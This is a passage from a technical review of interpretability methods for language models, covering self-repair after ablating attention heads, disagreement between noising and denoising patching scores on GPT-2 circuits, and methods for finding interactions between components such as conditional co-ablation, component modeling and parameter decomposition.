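self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Because the replacement comes from unrelated text, its direct effect is usually close to zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with a minus sign. In the earlier example, with a direct effect of 0.5 and a loss of 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

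The measure can also be negative when removing a helpful head makes the model lose more than the head's direct effect, because later components then perform worse too. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

A typical head has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In every model family they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, and ablating such a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

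The amount of repair can vary widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but on some tokens the repair was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so the model gave the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. For another head, 20.14, the loss from removing it showed no clear relation to its direct effect, even though its direct effects were significant.

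Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", holds for all late heads. This seems at odds with the tight relationship that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23. Part of the difference may arise because McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements per prompt and used only one kind of prompt. Such an average may be accurate and still poorly predict what one head does on one token.

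### Rescaling by the final normalization layer

Some of the heads that showed self-repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so no head or neuron comes after these heads, only the final normalization.

Let S be the number by which normalization divides the residual stream in the intact model, and S′ the number after the ablation. For a head in the last layer,

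Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where logit is the right token's original logit. The first term is the gain from rescaling what was already there, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, also rescaled. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has offset more than a third of the head's direct effect.

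Removing a head usually shrinks the LayerNorm divisor (from S to S′) because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of them under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Normalization repairs the effect of removing a part only in a limited sense. It multiplies all the logits by almost the same factor, so rescaling alone generally doesn't change which token has the highest logit. It does widen that token's lead over the others.

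Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but present this as a rough indication. They calculated the percentage for each token, set values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 to 100, and averaged the results. Without these limits, tokens with tiny direct effects produced extreme percentages. They note that the average could partly reflect about 30% of tokens where rescaling offset more than the head's entire direct effect.

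Elsewhere the paper describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. Both shares probably depend on the size of the ablated component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) intervened on only one or two neurons in newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

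### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism is erasure, which McGrath and colleagues had found in MLP layers and which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads the result and adds −0.7x, so that together they contribute 0.3x. The early component's direct effect is x, because this measure ignores the later component's response. But if ablating the early component also brings the later one's contribution to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the formula above, the self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x, even though no component has added anything new.

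This depends on a causal link between the two components. If a third component drove both of them, ablating the positive one would not change the negative one, and the model would lose the full x.

Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last MLP layer. They took the 2% of tokens where that MLP layer repaired the most damage, and on each token picked the neuron that repaired the most. Most of these neurons had lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

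A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When head 30.8 of Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens examined, which were again those where that effect was highest. It was not always the same neuron. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

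Picking the largest changes out of thousands makes a few neurons look more decisive than they are. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed by small amounts that largely canceled out, so the top neurons' repair can add up to more than the layer's total. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically lowered the right token's score in the intact model, so much of the other neurons' repair there must have some other source.

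### Where repair is weak or absent

Rushing and Nanda mention, without reporting a measurement, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, it promotes "B". Rushing and Nanda's measure covers only direct effects, but much of a previous-token head's effect comes from supplying information to other heads, so the measure may be poorly suited to detecting repair of previous-token heads.

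Later ablations of induction heads have had mixed results. In the study of GPT-2's communication map, Wang tested copying on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much the model's predictions improved from the first block to the second. Fixing the outputs of GPT-2 small's five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Doing the same to 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30.

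About two fifths of the copying remained after all five induction heads were ablated. The other 25 heads may have increased their contributions in response, or they may have been contributing all along. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the heads' direct effects before and after the ablation, in addition to the ablation scores. The same uncertainty applies to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), which reports that ablating one induction head in Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on pattern recognition, while ablating more than three effectively disabled it.

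Repair also depends on depth in models that don't process language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tests the effect of skipping layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers compensated for a skipped layer in the middle or later part of the network, but not for a skipped early layer. This resembles the Chinchilla result, where compensation closely followed the direct effect only past the early layers.

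*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is animate, found no backup circuits in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B or Qwen 3 4B. For each model, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score of at least 0.85, which means that it largely reproduces the full model's behavior. They removed its connections and repeated the search on what was left. No remaining circuit scored above 0.0005.

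Removing a whole circuit is a harsher test than the one in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues removed only the heads that perform the last step of the IOI task. The heads that supply the information about which name to copy kept working. Removing the whole circuit may also remove the information that a backup would need. The whole-circuit study notes that a backup could be spread over too many connections for its search to find.

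Recovery also seems to depend on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models on the IOI task, using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of that loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a quarter. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recovered 70%, but that figure comes from ablating whole layers on factual prompts, so it is not directly comparable with the Pythia results.

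Components also commonly oppose each other in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones.

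When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its opposing correction to match. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. But they found no such correction between neighboring layers in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so it cannot explain every case of self-repair.

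## How far can patching and ablation misrank components?

Researchers often identify a circuit by ranking all the attention heads on their patching scores and keeping the top ones. But a head's score depends on what the other components are doing, so the ranking does too. To measure how much this matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head by both noising and denoising on several tasks, in GPT-2 small and in other models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

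### How closely the two rankings agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. A value of 1 means that noising and denoising put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What differs between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
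| IOI, names swapped | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | All the names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The corrupted prompt has "01" in place of "32".

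Correlations were much lower in some larger models. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, where one ranking barely predicts the other.

Two methods can correlate poorly across all heads even when they rank the important heads similarly, because most heads barely affect any one task and a little noise can reshuffle them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes a fast way to estimate components' effects, reports a rank correlation of only 0.39 with exact patching over 1,024 heads, and attributes this mainly to about 900 heads with negligible effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, noising and denoising also rank the top heads differently, with only four heads in the top ten by both scores.

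### Why some tests hide the problem

The gap between the two scores is the interaction term, which shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations. To test this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of each of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The number of changed words doesn't reliably predict this distance. The gender bias prompts differ in one pronoun and the Greater-Than prompts in one number, yet the rankings match far less closely on these tasks than on subject-verb agreement.

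The two scores can also agree closely because both miss the same heads. When the two names in an IOI prompt are swapped, the corrupted prompt still repeats a name in the same positions. The heads that detect the repetition therefore output much the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes little. Noising with swapped names leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, while noising with unrelated names ranks one of them, head 5.5, second of all 144. So the correlation of 0.919 is weak evidence that either ranking is complete.

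Models compiled with Tracr hide the problem for a different reason. The effects of their components usually just add. In 99 of 129 programs, all interactions were close to zero. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

### Which heads each score misses

Head 9.9, a name mover, has the largest gap in the IOI circuit between its denoising score (2.575) and its noising score (0.294). Its effect is 89% smaller under noising, when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

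Part of the reason may be head 10.7, which suppresses "Mary" in the clean run when the name movers promote it. Removing 9.9's contribution also removes much of this suppression, so the net loss is small. The corrupted prompt contains three other names, so if a researcher inserts the clean output of 9.9 there, head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, and little suppression offsets the promotion.

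The table shows average scores over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. Ranks run from the most positive score (1) to the most negative (144), and some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
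| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
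| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising underrates heads that copy the right name. Head 9.6 copies the name directly, but corrupting it in a clean run improves the score, so it ranks third from last by noising. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by denoising and between 15 and 128 by noising. Keeping only the top 26 heads by noising would drop 9.6 and one of these backups.

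Denoising underrates heads that only supply information to other heads. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads help detect that "John" appears twice, and the S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. All nine detecting heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 ranks that high by denoising, with a score of 0.020. The S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising.

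These heads score close to zero under denoising because the components that depend on them are still processing the corrupted prompt. As in the AND circuit from the toy examples, restoring one head's signal that "John" is repeated does little when the other heads are processing three unrelated names.

Scores also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's rank by average score may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on a particular prompt.

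Researchers have found similar gaps on other tasks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies both noising and denoising to 71 prompt pairs. The two attention layers it singles out, 21 and 24, have much larger effects under noising, and the paper describes them as more necessary than sufficient. It then ranks components by the mean of the two scores. Layer 24 comes first, but the mean doesn't show how strongly its effect depends on the rest of the model.

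A different approach is to select heads using two tests together but report each test's score separately. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for heads in Pythia-410M that make its preference between two answer words depend on how often two symbols appear in the prompt. They measured how much of this dependence disappeared when they ablated a set of heads, and how much of it they could reproduce by patching in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other symbol count. Compared with a baseline selection method, choosing heads by both tests raised the patching score by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of four symbol orderings, but lowered the ablation score by 0.018 to 0.049.

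### Two kinds of backup

An obvious explanation for backup heads' low noising scores is that the name movers already perform the same function. If so, ablating the name movers should increase a backup's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating the three name movers together and measuring each backup's noising effect again.

The effects of three of the four backups that behave like name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) changed by at most 0.02, and the effect of the fourth, 10.6, rose by 0.10. The heads whose effects depended most on the name movers were ones that behave differently from them. Head 10.2, which attends equally to both names and copies both, went from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, which promotes the wrong name in the intact model, went from −0.36 to 0.24.

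Vaidvanathan and colleagues' result is compatible with the original discovery of the backups because they measured total effects, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after ablating the name movers. Without the name movers, a backup can add more to the logits even though removing it has no larger effect than before, because other backups may compensate.

Head 10.10's own interaction of −0.368 measures how the head's effect depends on everything else in the model at once, not which components are responsible. It therefore doesn't show that the head is redundant with the name movers, and its cross-interaction with them is only −0.015.

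Its sign can also mislead. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But their relationships with the S-inhibition heads are opposite:

- In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a detecting head, each head matters less once the other is ablated. The S-inhibition heads need the information that the detecting heads supply.
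- In all 8 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover, the cross-interaction is positive. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the harm done by head 10.7 halves, from −1.25 to −0.62.

MLP layers can overlap too. On the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This suggests that layer 2 partly compensates for layer 1. Earlier research had described the first MLP layers as mostly a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, ablating one layer would deprive the next of its input, so ablating both would lower the score by less than the sum.

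### When ablating more heads does less damage

Ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small might seem certain to do more damage on IOI than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. In fact it does less. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from the corrupted prompt and recorded how far the logit difference fell:

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
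| **Circuit intact** | 0 | 1.44 |
| **Circuit ablated** | 4.75 | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, ablating every head also lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone did.

If the two groups had separate effects that added up, ablating both would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. It actually lowers it by 3.68, and the difference is the cross-interaction, −2.52 before rounding. The rows of the table show where it comes from. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

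One possible reason is that the outside heads still process the clean prompt after the circuit is ablated. That prompt contains the wrong name twice, and the heads that normally keep the model from predicting it no longer carry that information. Ablating the outside heads too removes their access to the name.

A single number for the importance of these 118 heads would be misleading. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two components, the Shapley value of the other heads is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18. This makes them look almost irrelevant, although their effect is large in both conditions. The standard test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, so it measures only the 1.44.

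### Making effects add up by freezing the model's reactions

Some methods avoid interactions by holding more of the model fixed. An attention head's output depends on the residual stream in two ways, through the positions it attends to and through the information it reads from them. Freezing the attention pattern at its values on one prompt leaves only the second dependence, which is linear. Freezing the divisors in layer normalization and the nonlinear part of each MLP layer makes the rest of the model linear too. Contributions then add up exactly, and noising and denoising within the frozen model give the same score.

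In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this approach to build attribution graphs. They train a set of units called features to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, then draw a graph of how the active features affect each other on one prompt. They also add correction terms so that the frozen model's output matches the original exactly.

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs cannot show why a head attends where it does, which they say makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but leaves out how the model used the word "Aunt" to find it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show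 how the model selected that option.

They also tested the graphs against the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the frozen and original models in the same way, the changes were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that the frozen normalization is part of the cause.

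*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the missing information. Before softmax, a head's attention score for a position is a sum of terms, each pairing a feature at the attending position with a feature at the attended position. Listing the largest terms helps explain why the head attended to "Sally". But softmax makes positions compete for attention, and the method can't automatically explain why the head didn't attend to other positions instead.

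Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's attention heads to stop it from continuing with "Sally", but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suggest that without freezing, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally", as in the Hydra effect. Freezing prevents this compensation, so it can make a few heads seem sufficient to control a behavior that many heads support.

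Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, freeze how strongly each MLP neuron responds, as well as attention patterns and normalization. They can then divide the credit for an answer among the components that contributed to it, divide each component's credit among those that fed it, and so on back to the input. This takes one run of the model and no patching.

Their strongest evidence comes from five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component influences later attention heads or later MLP layers, then removed its output from what those later components read and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and this decline averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on MLP layers.

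These correlations are high, but the choice of components made the test easier. Chen and colleagues ablated about five components per layer, chosen to cover the full range of scores, and components with very different scores are easier to rank than a random sample. The researchers also ablated one component at a time, so they did not test whether the scores predict the effect of ablating several together.

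The method also gives high credit to some components that contribute to every prompt, whether or not the prompt involves the task. On IOI, head 0.11 receives 13.86% of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads. On matched prompts with no repeated name, it receives 14.40%. The share of head 3.0, which detects repeated names, falls from 4.39% to 0.21%. Comparing the two kinds of prompt shows which head is specific to the task, but the method was meant partly to avoid the need for a suitable second prompt.

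*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) freezes much the same quantities to approximate activation patching quickly. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on IOI, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for a standard gradient-based method. The 100 prompt pairs in the test had swapped names, and interactions tend to be small for such pairs. The result is good evidence that the approximation works for similar prompts, but it may be less accurate when the names are unrelated.

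### Attribution and patching in reward models

Reward models score how good a response is, and developers use them to train language models toward responses people prefer. The score is a single number, which makes attribution simple. A researcher can multiply each layer's output by the reward model's final weights to estimate how much that layer adds to the reward.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these attribution scores with noising effects in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, each with 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, so high attribution scores did not predict large patching effects. On a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, Skywork's last MLP layer had the highest attribution score, 5.60, but almost no effect when patched. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31.

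The correlations come from only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, and they range from −0.445 to 0.125. They are too few to tell how large the disagreement usually is.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for a missing late layer. This cannot explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no attention or MLP layer comes after it to compensate. The last MLP layer may add a similar amount for both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would change little. The attribution scores also leave out the rescaling by the final normalization. The two methods probably disagree about the early layers because attribution captures only what a layer adds directly to the output, while patching also captures its effect on later layers.

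## Can interactions be found without testing every combination?

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, far too many to ablate one by one. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it can miss an interaction completely, as it did in the three-part OR circuit. Larger groups quickly become too numerous, with 487,344 groups of three and about 17 million groups of four. Practical methods therefore test only a tiny share of the combinations, and the interactions they can find depend on which combinations they choose.

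### Removing a suspected set first

One approach starts from heads that already seem important. In conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues take such a set S, for example the three name movers, and measure every other head's ablation effect twice, once with S intact and once with S ablated. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows:

growth of A given S = E[z(S) − z(S ∪ {A})] − E[z(∅) − z({A})]

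Here z(M) is the model's full list of logits with the set M ablated, and E measures the size of a change in that list. E is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes E zero. Variance ignores the direction of a change, so the score also rises for a head that becomes more harmful.

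Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected in the intact model. In their example, which is in effect an OR circuit, q is 1 when S is working and 0 when it is ablated. The output of a backup head, b, is normally 1, and the model's answer is q + (1 − q)b. Another head, n, also outputs 1 but does not affect the answer.

While q is 1, the answer is 1 whatever b is. Ablating either the backup or n changes nothing, and the gradient (how fast the answer changes with the head's output) is zero for both. Any score computed from a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate the two heads equally. Once S is ablated, the answer equals b, so ablating the backup lowers the answer from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

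The method was tested on the IOI circuit to see whether the growth score could pick out the eight known backup heads from the 141 heads that remain after excluding the three name movers. Ablating the eight backups lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the two groups' separate effects.

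The results are ROC-AUC values. ROC-AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablations in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effects with the name movers ablated | 0.758 |
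| Growth when the name movers are ablated | 0.941 |
| Growth when a matched wrong set is ablated | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |

To choose the wrong sets, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much ablating them changed the output. Growth did not identify the backups after these ablations, so the score depends on which heads are ablated, not just on how much the ablation changes the output.

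An AUC of 0.941 means that, on average, about eight of the 133 heads that are not known backups rank above any given backup. Only four of the top eight heads by growth are known backups. The benchmark also favors the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their behavior with the name movers ablated. To check this, Gong and colleagues defined a second reference group of five heads using only the intact model. Growth also did well on this group, with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

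The last two rows of the table show a practical limit of the proof, which covers only scores computed from one head's activation, gradient and ablation effect. Real backups also tend to be active when the name movers are, and they attend to the same name. Both signs are present in the intact model. Only the attention score requires knowing what a name mover looks like.

Gong and colleagues argue that growth still finds a better set of heads. They ablated each score's top eight heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one after ablating the known backups. The two differed by an average of 0.99 for growth and 1.79 for correlated activity. With eight random heads they differed by 1.24, so growth's advantage over chance is modest on this test.

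The evidence is weaker outside the IOI task. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads plus ten more heads, chosen by each score in turn, and measured how much worse the models became at repeating a sequence. Averaged over model families, ablating the heads chosen by growth did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating randomly chosen heads. But ablating the heads chosen by a gradient-based score, computed on the intact model, did 6.9 times as much damage as the random choice.

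The method needs only 283 ablated runs over the prompts. Each head's change in logits is exactly the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to S. With three name movers, there are seven such terms per head. Measuring only the three pairwise terms takes 567 runs and gives an AUC of 0.927, so pairwise interactions provide most of the signal in this circuit.

Its main limit is that the researcher must supply S. Ablating just one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94, so a partial set is enough here, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduces the AUC to 0.74. The method also ablates only one candidate at a time. With the name movers ablated, ablating one backup lowers the logit difference by 0.102 on average, which would add up to 0.82 for all eight. Ablating all eight together lowers it by 1.02, so the backups seem to partly compensate for one another as well.

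### Fitting a model to random ablations

Sampling combinations at random requires no suspected set. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their approach component modeling. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Ablate a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, and record the model's output.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new subsets.
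3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were still working.

The fitted model is

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ

where the sum runs over the working components. The weight wᵢ estimates how much component i contributes, and b is the predicted output with everything ablated.

Shah and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. They ablated a component by setting its weights to zero, and measured the output as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They then ablated new random subsets of components and compared the true outputs with the predictions. As a baseline, they also predicted the effect of ablating components together by adding up the effects of ablating each one alone.

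| Model | Components | Share ablated | Random subsets used | Correlation, regression | Correlation, single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The regression predicted joint ablations better in all three models. A single ablation measures a component's effect with everything else intact, whereas the regression averages over contexts in which other components are missing too. Each regression weight is therefore a marginal effect that holds for the range of contexts sampled. When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of ResNet-50's components instead of the 5% used for fitting, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

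A correlation of 0.75 means that the linear model accounts for a little over half of the variation in the outputs. The rest is a mixture of interactions and estimation error. The toy circuits show what happens to the interactions. If A and B are each on half the time, the best linear fits are

A or B: output ≈ 1/4 + A/2 + B/2

A and B: output ≈ −1/4 + A/2 + B/2

The weights are the same for both circuits, and every prediction is off by 1/4. For example, the first formula predicts 1.25 when both components are on, but the true output is 1. With only 10% of components ablated, as in ResNet-18, B would be on most of the time, and A's weight would be much smaller in the OR circuit than in the AND circuit. A component can therefore have a small weight even if it has a large effect in a few contexts.

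Adding a term for each pair of filters would capture some interactions, but ResNet-18 has about 2.7 million pairs. Fifty thousand samples are too few to estimate that many terms without further assumptions, such as that nearly all of them are zero.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for a network with nonlinear interactions, but defend it on the grounds that it predicts well. They also note that setting weights to zero pushes activations outside their normal range. The regression predicts the effect of zeroing the weights, including any damage from the unusual activations.

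### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Damage of this kind can look like an interaction, because two odd values together may disrupt later layers more than either does alone. Li and Janson reduce it with optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that hurts the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for prompt x, M_A(x, a) is the prediction with component A's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it with gradient descent.

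No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so neither can do better. Resample ablation uses a random value, so its average loss is a weighted average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer caused 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation caused, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the individual prompt than the other replacements do. If so, most of what the standard ablations measure for a typical component is damage from the replacement value. But the constant is fitted to the task, so part of the gap may instead come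 from it supplying something useful that all IOI prompts have in common.

Optimal ablation does not stop other components from reacting. It uses the constant a* that minimizes the loss after later layers have responded, so the choice may even be biased toward values for which those layers compensate well. In the OR circuit, A's effect is zero for every constant as long as B is on. The best constant for A is also chosen with everything else intact, and a different one may be best once B is ablated too.

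### Splitting the weights into parts that survive joint ablation

The methods so far take the components as given. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights into new components, and trains them so that the ones not needed for a given prompt can be ablated in any combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

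One method splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, each subcomponent runs at some strength m between g and 1, so it stays at full strength if g = 1 and can have any strength from off to full if g = 0. Training keeps the output close to the original model's while making as few subcomponents important as possible.

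The earlier, stochastic version of the method draws the strengths at random. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversarial version, which uses gradients to search for the strengths that change the output most. This avoids testing every combination, which would be impossible.

Requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is ablated is stricter than requiring it only when all of them are ablated at once. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Ablating both changes nothing, but ablating either one alone changes the output, so both are important under the stricter rule. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of separate prompts. If one set of subcomponents explains the first prompt and another set explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

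Redundancy is a harder case. If A and B form an OR circuit and remain separate subcomponents, marking only one of them as important satisfies the rule, and the pressure to keep few subcomponents important favors doing so. The resulting short description would correctly show how the model can produce its output on that prompt, but it would leave out the backup subcomponent.

Training produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Running the model with only the important ones raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and running it with subcomponents at random strengths raised the loss to 2.84. These increases are noticeable, since the original model had a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

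The adversary found much worse combinations. The table shows how far the outputs moved, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

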